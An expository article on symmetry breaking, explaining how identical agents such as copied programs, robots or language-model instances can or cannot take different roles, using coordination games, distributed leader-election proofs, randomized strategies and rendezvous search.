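# Symmetry breaking when identical agents must take different roles

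## Matching choices, different choices and what identical agents share

Symmetry breaking is the process by which agents that start out alike come to act differently. Game theory, distributed computing and robotics all deal with it, and the hardest case is when the agents are copies of a single program. For example, two delivery robots running the same software might arrive at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. One has to go first while the other waits. If the software makes both go, they meet in the middle, and if it makes both wait, neither moves. Cleverer software does not obviously help, since any reason one copy finds for going first, the other finds too.

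*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video from July 2024 in which two Waymo robotaxis hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well around human drivers, who take the gap, but two cars that both yield come to a standstill. *GameChat* (2025), a paper on robots that talk to each other in tight spaces, considers two robots moving at the same speed and at the same distance from the point where their paths cross. They deadlock if neither drives on and collide if both do.

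### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. In the simplest games, everyone chooses once, at the same time, without seeing the others' choices.

A strategy is a plan for choosing an action, such as "always take A" or "toss a coin, take A on heads and B on tails". Game theorists call the second kind mixed. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its value is the average payoff weighted by those probabilities. A Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium, for short) is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because this definition considers only one player changing at a time, an equilibrium can be poor for everybody.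 A game can also have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't specify which one to expect.

Most of what follows uses three small games. Rows are the first player's actions and columns are the second player's. Each cell lists the first player's payoff, followed by the second's.

In the matching game, the players score only if they choose the same action. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, use this table to explain the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a coordination problem. Their example is a group that could meet in Princeton or New Brunswick and does not mind which, as long as everyone goes to the same town.

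| Matching game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a different-choice game, the players get a reward only if they choose different actions. The smallest version, with two players and two actions, is called the XOR game, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

| XOR game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) also defines a larger version, in which any number of players must each pick a different action. Lewis's search party is an everyday case, because the searchers do best when each takes a different area.

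The crossing game models the two robots in the corridor. If one proceeds and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1, because it still gets through, but later. If both yield, neither moves and each gets 0. If both proceed, they collide and each gets −4.

| Crossing game | Proceed | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −4, −4 | 2, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

All three games are symmetric, meaning that a player who plays *a* against *b* gets the same payoff whether they are the first or the second player. The crossing game is symmetric even though the two payoffs in each of its good cells differ, because whoever proceeds gets the 2.

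The games have different equilibria. In the matching game, both players taking A is an equilibrium, and so is both taking B. In the XOR game, neither is an equilibrium, because either player would gain by switching. Instead, it is an equilibrium for one player to take A and the other B, in either order. The crossing game works the same way. If the other robot yields, proceeding scores 2 and yielding scores 0. If the other robot proceeds, yielding scores 1 and proceeding scores −4. Each robot does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the two good outcomes are asymmetric equilibria, which are stable outcomes in which players in identical positions do different things.

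Both games also have an equilibrium in which the players randomize in the same way. In the XOR game, each player tosses a fair coin, and they succeed half the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because A and B do equally well against a fair coin. This strategy is symmetric, meaning that every player follows it, but it earns only half the available payoff. The crossing game's random equilibrium is also much worse than either asymmetric one.

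The crossing game resembles the better-known game of Chicken, but differs in what happens when both players yield. In the version of Chicken given in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), both players get 0 if both yield, while a player who yields alone gets −1, so yielding together is better than yielding alone. In a corridor, two robots that both yield are stuck, so each would rather wait while the other goes than have both wait.

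The difference between matching and differing also appears in experiments with actual copies of a model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models played one-shot games against other instances of themselves, with no communication. Several of the smaller open models beat the equilibrium benchmark when the choices had to match, but came close to the worst possible result when the choices had to differ. Two commercially hosted models did far better. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports a similar case in which all the agents ran the same model. When they acted only on what all of them could see, they went for the same target in a task that needed them to spread out.

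### What makes two agents copies

"Identical" is a slippery word here, and a good deal of confusion comes from using it for three things at once. Patil and colleagues supply a definition strict enough to work with. Two agents are identical if the same input and the same string of random bits always lead both to the same output, and neither has a hidden source of further randomness. One can write this as a single function *f* that both agents run:

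action of agent 1 = *f*(*x*₁, *r*₁)

action of agent 2 = *f*(*x*₂, *r*₂)

Here *x* is the agent's input, which includes everything it observes and remembers, and *r* is its random bits. The agents are copies because they share *f*. Depending on the situation, they may differ in *x*, *r* or both.

For a language model, *f* is the trained network and its sampling code, *x* is the prompt, and *r* is the sequence of random draws used to choose each next word. Two instances with the same prompt and the same draws write the same text. Hayler and colleagues pair a model with itself and give both instances the same description of the game, but then tell one that it is "Alice" and the other that it is "Bob", so the two instances run the same procedure on different inputs.

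Their corridor test, a game called Narrow Tunnel, has the same feature. Two agents start at opposite ends of a row of tiles and must trade places, but the middle tile holds only one of them. GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of 50 runs and Grok 4.1 Fast in none. One agent starts on the left and the other on the right, and each agent's input includes that fact, so the models plausibly used this existing difference rather than having to create one.

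Identical agents can receive different inputs and still choose the same action. The two Waymo cars presumably ran the same software, the kind of case Tewolde and colleagues mention when they discuss agents that have to act alike. Their cameras must have recorded different scenes, yet both cars yielded. The difference in inputs helps only if *f* maps one input to "proceed" and the other to "yield".

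A shared rule that turns a difference between players into an assignment of roles is a convention. Lepore and Stone retell Lewis's example of a dropped telephone call. If both people redial at the same time, the call fails, and if neither does, they never finish talking, so exactly one must dial. In the town where Lewis grew up, the original caller redialled and the other person waited. The opposite rule would have worked equally well, as is typical of conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a wider sense in which conventions are regularities with alternatives that are in some sense just as good, like the side of the road people drive on, and need no explicit agreement.

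Two strangers who need a convention must first coordinate on which one to use. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, shows that when nobody cares which role they get, choosing between two equally good conventions has the same structure as the matching game. Copies avoid this problem because a rule written into *f* is the same for both, but there may be no difference between them for the rule to use as input.

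### Labels for players and labels for actions

A player label is a publicly known mark that distinguishes one player from another. If both robots know that one is unit 1 and the other is unit 2, and each knows which it is, those numbers are player labels. An action label is a name that all players use for an action, such as "the north door". Shared action labels help copies choose the same action, but they do not by themselves distinguish the copies from each other.

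Tewolde and colleagues use a game to show the value of shared action labels. Two players each pick a colour. If they match on yellow, blue or green, each gets 12 points; if they match on red, each gets 10; if they don't match, both get 0. Players with no shared way to tell the three 12-point colours apart would have to choose among them at random, which earns 4 points on average, so they do better with red, the only colour they can identify by its payoff. Suppose instead that the players are copies that share the colour names and use no randomness. If their procedure picks the alphabetically first colour among those with the highest payoff, both pick blue and get 12 points every time.

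Any other rule that singles out one colour would work as well, as long as both players single out the same one. Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) states that players who use different standards to judge what stands out generally have no unique focal point. Two deterministic copies given the same list must use the same standards.

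Whether a task requires agents to choose the same action or different ones depends partly on how the actions are labelled. Bhaskar shows this by swapping the names of the second player's two actions in the XOR game, which turns it into the matching game even though nothing else has changed.

Suppose two robots meet in a wider corridor, where they can just squeeze past each other if one takes the north wall and the other takes the south wall. Identical robots can do this by following the same instruction, "keep right", because they face in opposite directions and so have different walls on their right. *GameChat* notes that robot designers use right-hand rules of this kind. The narrow corridor has no second lane, so one robot must go first, and "keep right" does not determine which.

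### Who gets the better role

Bhaskar uses one payoff table to cover role-division problems with and without a conflict over who gets which role. Both players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, one gets *x* and the other gets 1. When *x* = 1, this is the XOR game, and the only task is to assign the roles, because neither player cares who takes which. With any other value of *x*, their interests conflict because both prefer the role with the higher payoff. Setting *x* = 2 gives the crossing game, except for the penalty for a collision.

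Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe a case where the only problem is assigning roles. One group of people needs a ride home, another needs a ride to work, and two identical self-driving taxis are available. The taxis share a payoff of 2 if they split up and 1 if both make the same trip, which is the XOR game with a point added to every cell. Their interests don't conflict, but they have no way to settle which taxi makes which trip. In another version, one taxi has a permit only for the workplace and the other only for the residential area, so the permits settle it.

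The division is hard even when the agents' interests don't conflict. If one company owned both robots in the crossing game and cared only about the total, either order of passage would be worth 3 and there would be no conflict, but the company would still need exactly one robot to proceed. Conflict matters later, once agents can bid for a role or argue over it, because each then has a reason to claim the better one, and copies in the same position will both claim it.

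### What can separate copies

Patil and colleagues trace the asymmetry that identical agents need to two places, the environment and the protocol the agents run. The most direct source is independent randomness, where each copy draws its own random bits and the draws may differ. The history of play can also distinguish the copies once they have happened to act differently, and *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyses players who use such precedents to achieve and maintain coordination. Player labels work if each copy knows its own label and the shared procedure attaches a role to it. Outside signals and circumstances can give the copies different inputs, such as a light that shows green at one end of a corridor and red at the other. Messages can make a private difference public, as when two robots each send a random number and the one with the higher number goes first.

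## Why identical agents cannot reason their way into different roles

If nothing distinguishes the two robots in the narrow corridor at the start, greater intelligence won't help them take different roles. They could remember every earlier meeting, build detailed models of each other and negotiate for an hour before either one moves, and they would still be identical. A short proof shows this.

### Equal states stay equal

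Divide time into steps, and call everything a copy currently holds in memory its state. At each step, a copy takes its state, what it observes and the message its partner has just sent, and works out a new state, an action and a message to send back. Both copies use the same function *f* for this, so without randomness:

(new state, action, outgoing message) = *f*(state, observation, incoming message)

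Suppose the copies start in the same state with no messages in transit, act at the same moments and always observe the same things. At any step where their states and incoming messages match, each copy feeds the same state, message and observation into the same function, so both reach the same new state, take the same action and send the same message. Each message goes to the other copy, so their incoming messages also match at the next step. Since their states and incoming messages match at step 0, by induction they match at every step. The copies therefore never act differently, so they never score in the XOR game.

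*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) proves this as a lemma for networks of processes that communicate by messages, and applies it to choosing a leader. If one process declares itself leader, every process in an equivalent position does the same.

The proof holds whatever *f* computes, whether that is a long chain of reasoning, a simulation of the partner or an opening line in a negotiation. If one robot announces "I'll go first", the other announces the same thing at the same time, and if one then gives way, so does the other. Training doesn't help either. Patil and colleagues point out that two agents that share one deterministic policy and see the same thing in the XOR game get zero however long they are trained.

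What the proof does depend on is determinism, simultaneous moves and symmetric observations.

If the agents are not deterministic, each can toss its own coin, and they can take different roles once their tosses differ. But no procedure can guarantee that this happens within a fixed number of steps. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains that a procedure that always worked within ten steps, for example, would have to work even when every coin landed heads, and in that case the agents would all act the same way, just as deterministic agents do.

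If the copies don't move simultaneously, the second can react to the first. Both can follow the rule "take A if your partner has not moved yet, and otherwise take whatever your partner did not take". Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, note that two linked processors can choose a leader if only one of them is active at a time, but not if they run in lockstep. But something has to decide who moves first, and Patil and colleagues observe that copies who must settle the order among themselves face the different-choice game again.

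Real machines rarely act at exactly the same instant. Boldi and colleagues argue that if processors run at random speeds, an exact tie has probability zero. But a small lead helps only if the other agent can notice it in time. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes bargainers who need a minute to record an offer. If two bargainers begin their offers within the same minute, the offers are effectively simultaneous, because neither bargainer can respond to the other's. The same is true of robots that set off a tenth of a second apart but need half a second to see each other move.

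Dropping the assumption of symmetric observations gives *f* different inputs, but a difference that is obvious on a map of the network may never reach the agents. Boldi and colleagues draw a network in which one node has a unique position, and prove that the network's processors still cannot elect a leader. Conversely, processors that look interchangeable on a map can sometimes be distinguished. In another network they consider, two processors are each linked to the same three others, and there are no other links. The two look interchangeable, but if each of the three has numbered its links 1 and 2, one of the two must be at the end of more links numbered 1, because three is odd. The three can tell that processor that it has more.

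### Angluin's ring

Dana Angluin established the classic impossibility result in 1980 for processors that have no identifiers and all run the same program. They have to elect a leader, so exactly one must end up in a state that marks it as leader, and all the others in a state that marks them as non-leaders. For two agents this is the same as solving the XOR game, since "leader" and "non-leader" are different roles. In larger groups, electing a leader is enough to distinguish all the agents because, as Boldi and colleagues note, the leader can number the rest.

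Angluin showed that no single deterministic program can do this in finite time on rings of every size. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument with a ring of four processors, numbered here from 1 to 4, although the processors do not know their numbers. If all four act in lockstep, the induction above already proves the result. The argument also works when they take turns. Processors 1 and 3 are opposite each other, with 2 and 4 as their shared neighbours. If 1 moves and then 3 moves, 3 sees exactly what 1 saw and reaches the same state, because 2 and 4 are in equal states and have not moved in between. The same happens when 2 moves and then 4, so opposite processors are in the same state after every such round. If one processor ever decides that it is the leader, the opposite one does too, and the ring has two leaders. Otherwise the election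 never ends. The result holds whether or not the processors know that there are four of them.

The same trick works against any ring with a composite number of processors. A ring of six, for example, splits into two evenly spaced sets of three, and no two members of a set are neighbours, so moving one member doesn't change what the next one sees. In a ring of five, the only evenly spaced set is the whole ring, which does contain neighbours. According to Boldi and colleagues, Burns and Pachl later showed that rings of prime size can elect a leader, provided that only one processor moves at a time. The pair of linked processors could do so because two is prime. A ring of prime size still can't elect a leader if all its processors move in lockstep.

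In *On The Smallest Grain of Salt to Get a Unique Identity*, Blanchard and Guerraoui ask how much asymmetry identical agents need to take different roles. Earlier work had relied on irregular wiring or independent random bits, but they show that the timing of events can also be enough. Processes that know how many of them there are can all obtain different identifiers if and only if events eventually give each one a different causal past, meaning a different record of everything that could have influenced it. The induction therefore has a converse, since agents whose histories come to differ can take different roles, given a suitable program.

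### Predicting the partner

Knowing that they reason identically does not help the copies choose different actions. Each copy's partner ought to be easy to predict, and in the XOR game a player with a correct prediction only has to do the opposite. But when one copy reasons, "It will take A, so I'll take B," the other does too, and both head for B. If each foresees this, it switches back to A, and then foresees that as well. The copies may stop after one correction or after a thousand, but *f* determines when, so they stop at the same point and choose the same action.

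In the XOR game, no deterministic procedure can both predict its own copy correctly and play the best reply to that prediction. Let *a* be the action that *f* produces. A copy that predicts its partner correctly must predict *a*, and the best reply to *a* is the other action. If the copy plays that reply, then *f* produces the other action, and the prediction was wrong. The matching game doesn't have this problem, because the best reply to A is A. If the copies in the XOR game can randomize, each may correctly expect its partner to toss a fair coin, but then both actions are equally good, so the prediction gives the copy no reason to choose one over the other.

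Learning from experience leads to the same place. In fictitious play, a simple model of learning, each player assumes that its partner will choose actions with the frequencies seen so far, and takes the best reply. Let two copies play the XOR game this way, and let each begin as if it had already seen half a B:

| Round | A's counted so far | B's counted so far | Both copies choose |
|---|---|---|---|
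| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | B |

Identical agents that learn from each other's past choices can keep switching actions together forever. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) gives an example in which the players also have a conflict of interest. If they choose different actions, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and if they choose the same action, both get nothing. Both players take the first action in two thirds of the rounds and the second in the rest, always together, so they score zero every time. Their beliefs about each other still approach the random equilibrium, so they are doing well by the usual test for this kind of learning. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern. Identical agents might well notice it, but they would do so in the same round, and noticing it would give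 neither a reason to be the one that changes.

Sela and Herreiner (1997) prove in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that learners who remember the whole history eventually coordinate in almost every two-player, two-action coordination game. The Fudenberg and Kreps example belongs to the small set of exceptions, where the payoffs line up exactly. This seriously limits what the example implies about people, but copies with the same payoffs are in the exceptional set by construction.

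The failure is much more robust when agents have short memories. Sela and Herreiner also consider learners who remember only the last *k* rounds. If the two players prefer different outcomes, and each values its preferred outcome more than *k* − 1 times as much as the other outcome, then for some starting beliefs they never coordinate. With a memory of two rounds, any preference by each player for its own better role is enough. The players make the same mismatched choices for two rounds, both switch for one round, and then both switch back. Their payoffs needn't be equal, so agents can differ somewhat and still keep switching at the same time.

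### Shared names and the relabelling trick

Copies need less to match than to differ. The table shows what two deterministic copies can guarantee in the matching and XOR games, depending on which labels they share.

| | No player labels | Shared player labels |
|---|---|---|
| No shared action labels | Neither | Neither |
| Shared action labels | Matching | Matching and different choices |

To picture the top row, imagine that each copy has two unmarked buttons, one for action A and one for action B, with the order scrambled separately for each. "The top button" may then mean A to one copy and B to the other. (Schelling says that a game truly without clues would need scrambled labels like these as well as perfectly symmetrical payoffs.) If both copies press the top button, they choose the same action half the time. Knowing which copy is unit 1 doesn't help, because "unit 1 presses the top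 button and unit 2 the bottom one" also gives the same action half the time. Once both see the buttons marked A and B, they can match by following "press A". To be sure of differing, they need an instruction such as "unit 1 presses A and unit 2 presses B", which requires labels for both the copies and the buttons.

Bhaskar's relabelling seems to offer a way round this. Swapping the names of one player's actions turns the XOR game into the matching game, which is easy for copies with shared action labels.

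Only one of the copies may swap the names. Write the actions as 0 and 1. Each copy settles on a name *n* and has a translation bit *t*, which is 1 if it swaps the names and 0 if it doesn't. Its action is *n* XOR *t*, which is *n* when *t* is 0 and the opposite when *t* is 1. Both copies settle on the same *n*, so their actions differ exactly when their translation bits differ. If both swap or neither does, they are still in the XOR game. The instruction "player 2 swaps the names" works only if each copy knows whether it is player 2. With relabelling, the copies need different translation bits to take different actions, and they still need a source for that difference.

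Sometimes the surroundings provide it. When robots keep right in a wide corridor, the direction each one faces does the translating.

Bhaskar uses the relabelled game for a different purpose. His players share no action labels that could help them choose, so even after the swap they cannot tell which of two equally good outcomes to aim for. He concludes that they can count on an outcome only if it treats them alike and gives them a higher payoff than every other outcome that does so. Copies that share action labels can use them to choose, as they did in the colour game, so their only difficulty is the swap.

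### Symmetry and rationality

Game theorists reached a similar conclusion by asking what a theory of rational play may recommend. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to select one equilibrium as the solution of each game in which the players cannot make binding agreements. The XOR game makes this difficult because it has two equally good equilibria. Bhaskar describes their criterion of symmetry invariance, which requires the chosen equilibrium to stay the same when someone relabels the players or their strategies. The equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin meets this criterion, but "Player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B" does not, because exchanging the players' names turns it into the opposite assignment.

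Symmetry invariance rests on different grounds from the induction, which is about what two programs will do. Symmetry invariance is a condition on a theory that uses only the structure of the game, and that structure provides no basis for selecting one assignment over its mirror image.

Schelling attacked the underlying idea in an appendix titled "For the Abandonment of Symmetry in Game Theory". He was criticizing Harsanyi's earlier work on bargaining, which assumed that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would concede himself in the same position. Schelling imagines two people who may divide $100 if they can agree how. They readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B, because both expected that split and each knew the other expected it. Schelling argues that neither made a mistake, since all their beliefs were correct, and that writing symmetry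 into the definition of rationality "begs the question".

Schelling's own account starts from coordination. Two players can divide $100 to the nearest penny in 9,999 ways that give each of them something, and they must converge on one, so they need a clue. An equal split is one clue. A sign on the blackboard that gives A $80 and B $20 is another, and rational people may follow it. In a footnote, he applies this to a game discussed by Luce and Raiffa, which has two asymmetric equilibria. They had argued that any reason one player finds for a strategy has a counterpart for the other, so it seems inevitable that both lose. Schelling replies that the game may have asymmetries once somebody presents it in a real context, and that "the object is to exploit them". He considers it a question for experiment whether players can find a usable clue.

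Schelling also thought perfect symmetry was a strange place to begin. If everybody runs equally fast and knows it, every race ends in a tie and nobody has a reason to run. If a bargainer starts to shout down his opponent, he finds the opponent doing the same. Schelling took these examples as signs that theorists had assumed away everything interesting. That seems right for human bargaining, but the examples accurately describe exact copies with equal inputs.

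So Schelling's objection succeeds against the claim that rationality by itself requires people to behave symmetrically, but it doesn't affect the induction, which assumes nothing about rationality. Schelling concedes the corresponding case, in which two equilibria favour different players and the strategies carry no labels. He sees at best a random chance of reaching either equilibrium. Deterministic copies lack even that chance, because they have no separate coins to toss and so cannot use the coin-toss solution that symmetry invariance allows.

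Identical copies can take different roles when their inputs differ. The sign on the blackboard settles the division if each copy knows whether it is A or B and *f* follows the sign, but it is useless if the copies cannot tell which of them is A. A theory that required them to ignore their letters would make them toss coins unnecessarily. Schelling's advice to exploit asymmetries may even suit copies better than people. Two people can read the same clue differently, and the one it disfavours has to discipline himself to take the smaller share. Copies read the clue with the same function, and the one labelled B takes the $20 if the function assigns it to B.

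## Independent randomness and its price

Two copies with the same inputs can still take different roles if each draws its own random bits. In the XOR game, both could follow the rule "draw a number between 0 and 1, take A if it is below 0.5, and otherwise take B". If one copy draws 0.31 and the other 0.84, the first takes A and the second takes B. But the two draws often fall on the same side of 0.5, and then the copies fail.

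### Why the bits must be independent

Random bits can't break symmetry if both copies draw the same ones. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Two copies with the same seed draw the same sequence, so the proof that equal states stay equal still applies. If the copies share a seed with probability *c*, their chance of success with fair coins falls from 1/2 to (1 − *c*)/2.

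Real machines have ended up with the same random bits by accident. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) cites a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

Fraigniaud and colleagues also work out how much sharing of random bits a group can tolerate and still elect a leader. In their model, each agent has one source of random bits, and agents with the same source get the same bits. When the agents communicate only by posting anonymous messages that everyone can read, they eventually elect a leader with probability 1 if and only if at least one agent has a source to itself. Otherwise, every agent is always in the same state as at least one other agent. For example, five agents fail if two share one source and the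 other three share another.

The same five agents can succeed if each pair has a private channel. The two agents that share the first source pair off with two of the three that share the second, and the remaining agent becomes the leader. In general, private channels guarantee success if and only if the sizes of the groups sharing each source have no common divisor greater than 1. Four agents split into two groups of two can fail, because pairing off may leave no one unpaired.

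### How often one shared strategy succeeds

Suppose each copy in the XOR game independently takes A with probability *p*. The chance that the first takes A and the second takes B is *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so:

chance of success = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This probability is 0.18 when *p* is 0.9, and it peaks at 1/2 when *p* is 1/2. The copies can't do better than a fair coin in a single round, however long they reason about which *p* to use.

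With *n* players and *n* actions, every player has to take a different action. Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the probabilities that the shared strategy gives to the actions. Each of the *n*! assignments in which all players take different actions has probability *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. This product is largest when all the probabilities equal 1/*n*, so the best possible chance of success is *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

Choosing a single leader is much easier. If each player volunteers with probability 1/*n*, the chance that exactly one does is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which stays above 1/e, or about 0.37, however large the group is.

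| Players | All take different actions | Exactly one volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.39 |

When Patil and colleagues trained networks that all agents shared, their baseline methods levelled off near the first two values in the middle column, at about 0.5 with two players and about 0.22 when policies trained with two players had to control three. They describe these baselines as deterministic, but 0.5 is the score two agents would get by flipping separate fair coins. Two agents that always took the same action would have scored 0.

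Spare actions help. Proposition 4.1 of *Theory of Scene* covers *N* agents that each pick one of *K* targets, where *K* is at least *N*. If all the agents draw independently from the same distribution, the chance that they pick different targets is at most:

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

The agents reach this bound by choosing each target with equal probability. The second agent then has to avoid one target, the third two, and so on, as in the birthday problem. When there are as many targets as agents, the bound is again *n*!/*n*ⁿ. Ten agents choosing among a hundred targets all pick different ones at most 63% of the time.

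When two agents choose from eight targets, the chance that they pick different ones is at most 7/8. Dividing all eight without a collision takes four steps, in which the agents choose from eight, six, four and finally two targets, and the last step is the XOR game. The chance that they never collide is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. These limits hold for any language model, any shared prompt and any temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are). They don't apply when labels lead the agents to use different distributions, an exception that the experiments in *Theory of Scene* use.

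The figure of 0.27 also assumes that the agents keep drawing from a shared distribution after the first step. If that step succeeds, they have taken different targets. Agents that remember which target they took could use that difference to divide the other six, so only the first step would depend on chance and the limit would be 7/8.

Spreading choices evenly gives identical agents the best chance of choosing differently, but it works poorly when they need to choose the same target. Two agents that spread their choices evenly over eight targets pick the same one only an eighth of the time, whereas identical agents can always match by putting all the probability on one target.

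The loss from a shared strategy can be far greater than in the XOR game. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The team scores 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. If every agent follows the same policy, each of the two winning combinations has probability at most 1/2ⁿ, so the team earns at most 2/2ⁿ of what agents with separate policies could earn. For ten agents, that is about 0.2%.

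Much of this loss comes from how strict the game is. If any five-five split counted as a success, ten agents tossing fair coins would succeed about 25% of the time. But the game requires particular agents to be on the same side, and the shared policy cannot tell which agent is which. Kuba and colleagues therefore show how much sharing one policy can hurt performance, but not how much it usually does.

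### The crossing game

In the crossing game, a robot gets 2 for proceeding alone, 1 for yielding while the other proceeds, 0 if both yield and −4 if both proceed. Suppose its partner proceeds with probability *q*. Then:

payoff from proceeding = −4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 6*q*

payoff from yielding = *q*

The two are equal when *q* = 2/7. If both robots proceed with probability 2/7, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is the symmetric equilibrium. Each robot earns 2/7 on average, or about 0.29.

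Now suppose that the robots are copies and a programmer has to choose one probability *p* for both. They both proceed with probability *p*², which costs each of them 4. They take different roles with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and each then earns 1.5 on average. So the average payoff per robot is:

−4*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 7*p*²

This is greatest at *p* = 3/14, where it equals 9/28, or about 0.32.

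| | Both proceed | One proceeds | Both yield | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Equilibrium mix, 2/7 | 8% | 41% | 51% | 0.29 |
| Best common mix, 3/14 | 5% | 34% | 62% | 0.32 |
| Roles settled | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |

Flipping a fair coin gives the robots their best chance of taking different roles, but they crash so often that they would do better to yield every time. Even if both move with the best shared probability, they average only about a fifth of what they would if they had some way to settle their roles.

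The two mixes differ because the equilibrium condition ignores each robot's effect on its partner. At the equilibrium mix, a small increase in one robot's probability of proceeding leaves its own payoff unchanged but reduces its partner's. A programmer who sets the probability for both robots has to count that loss, and so chooses a lower probability.

The best common mix, proceeding 3/14 of the time, is not an equilibrium. Against a partner using that mix, always proceeding earns about 0.71 and always yielding about 0.21. A robot that could change alone would therefore always proceed, but the robots are copies, so both would change and they would collide. If the robots belong to rival companies that can each rewrite their own software, proceeding 2/7 of the time is the more realistic prediction.

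### When the best shared strategy is an equilibrium

The gap between the two mixes disappears if the robots share their payoffs. Suppose one company owns both robots and each robot's payoff is the pair's total, which is 3 if exactly one proceeds, −8 if both do and 0 if neither does. Proceeding then gives an expected payoff of 3 − 11*q*, and yielding gives 3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 3/14, so the best common mix is now also an equilibrium.

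Emmons and colleagues prove that in every common-payoff game, meaning a game in which all players always receive the same payoff, a locally best symmetric strategy leaves no player able to gain by changing alone, however large the change. A symmetric strategy is locally best if the players can't raise their payoff by all making the same small change to it.

The proof is by contradiction. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all the players could instead shift a tiny probability *ε* towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them then acts differently is roughly proportional to *ε*, while the chance that two or more do is roughly proportional to *ε*². When *ε* is small enough, almost all the effect comes from cases where one player switches alone, and those cases raise the payoff. The small shared change would therefore improve the payoff, so the original strategy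 was not locally best.

The last step of this argument fails in the original crossing game. A robot gains by switching to proceeding, but its partner loses, so the switch needn't raise the average.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a symmetric equilibrium can be a very poor shared strategy. Emmons and colleagues describe a version of their taxi problem in which each group of passengers is large enough to need both taxis, so the taxis have to make the same trip. Tossing fair coins is also an equilibrium here, but the taxis would do better with any shared bias towards one of the trips.

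The theorem implies that once a team's training has reached a locally best shared strategy, the result can improve only if at least two agents change. For example, the two identical taxis can get stuck choosing by fair coin flips, which earns 1.5 on average, when always splitting up would earn 2.

The equilibrium is nonetheless unstable. If one player in the XOR game drifts to taking A 60% of the time and the other drifts to 40%, their chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.52, and each has a reason to move further in the same direction. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate games, small changes that differ between players can always improve a locally best symmetric strategy that involves randomizing. In randomly generated games with two to five players and as many actions, the best symmetric strategy they found was of this kind in 36% to 60% of cases. This instability helps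 agents that learn separately, because an accidental difference between them can grow into a division of roles, but exact copies that always update together never develop such a difference.

Sometimes copies shouldn't try to divide roles. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each get 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* while the other nine choose *c*. The second outcome is better, but robots with one shared strategy can reach it at most 39% of the time. Unless that outcome gave each robot about 2.6 or more, they would do better to choose *a* every time.

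### Searching for each other

The loss from sharing a strategy can also be measured in time. In rendezvous search, two players look for each other among *n* places, each visiting one place at every step. Steve Alpern posed the problem in 1976 with two rooms of *n* telephones each, where every phone is wired to one in the other room. A player in each room picks up one phone at a time and says hello until the two are on the same line. The players have no shared names for the phones or places, so they cannot agree on one.

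Two players trying to meet at one of *n* locations do so fastest by taking different roles. One stays put while the other searches, a plan known as "wait for mommy". If the first attempt counts as time 0, they meet after (*n* − 1)/2 steps on average. Identical players can't assign these roles. If both wait, they never meet unless they started in the same place. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026) note in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* that any shared deterministic plan has an infinite expected meeting time, since the players may chase each other forever.

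In the standard solution, by Anderson and Weber, each player chooses its role at random. With *n* places, each player has a fixed probability of returning to its starting place and waiting there for *n* − 1 steps. Otherwise, it tours all the other places in a random order. If the players haven't met by the end, they both choose again. With two places, the best shared strategy is to pick a place at random each time, which takes one step on average, compared with half a step when the roles are settled. With four places, the Anderson–Weber strategy takes about 2.57 steps, compared with 1.5, and with five it takes about 3.38, compared with 2.

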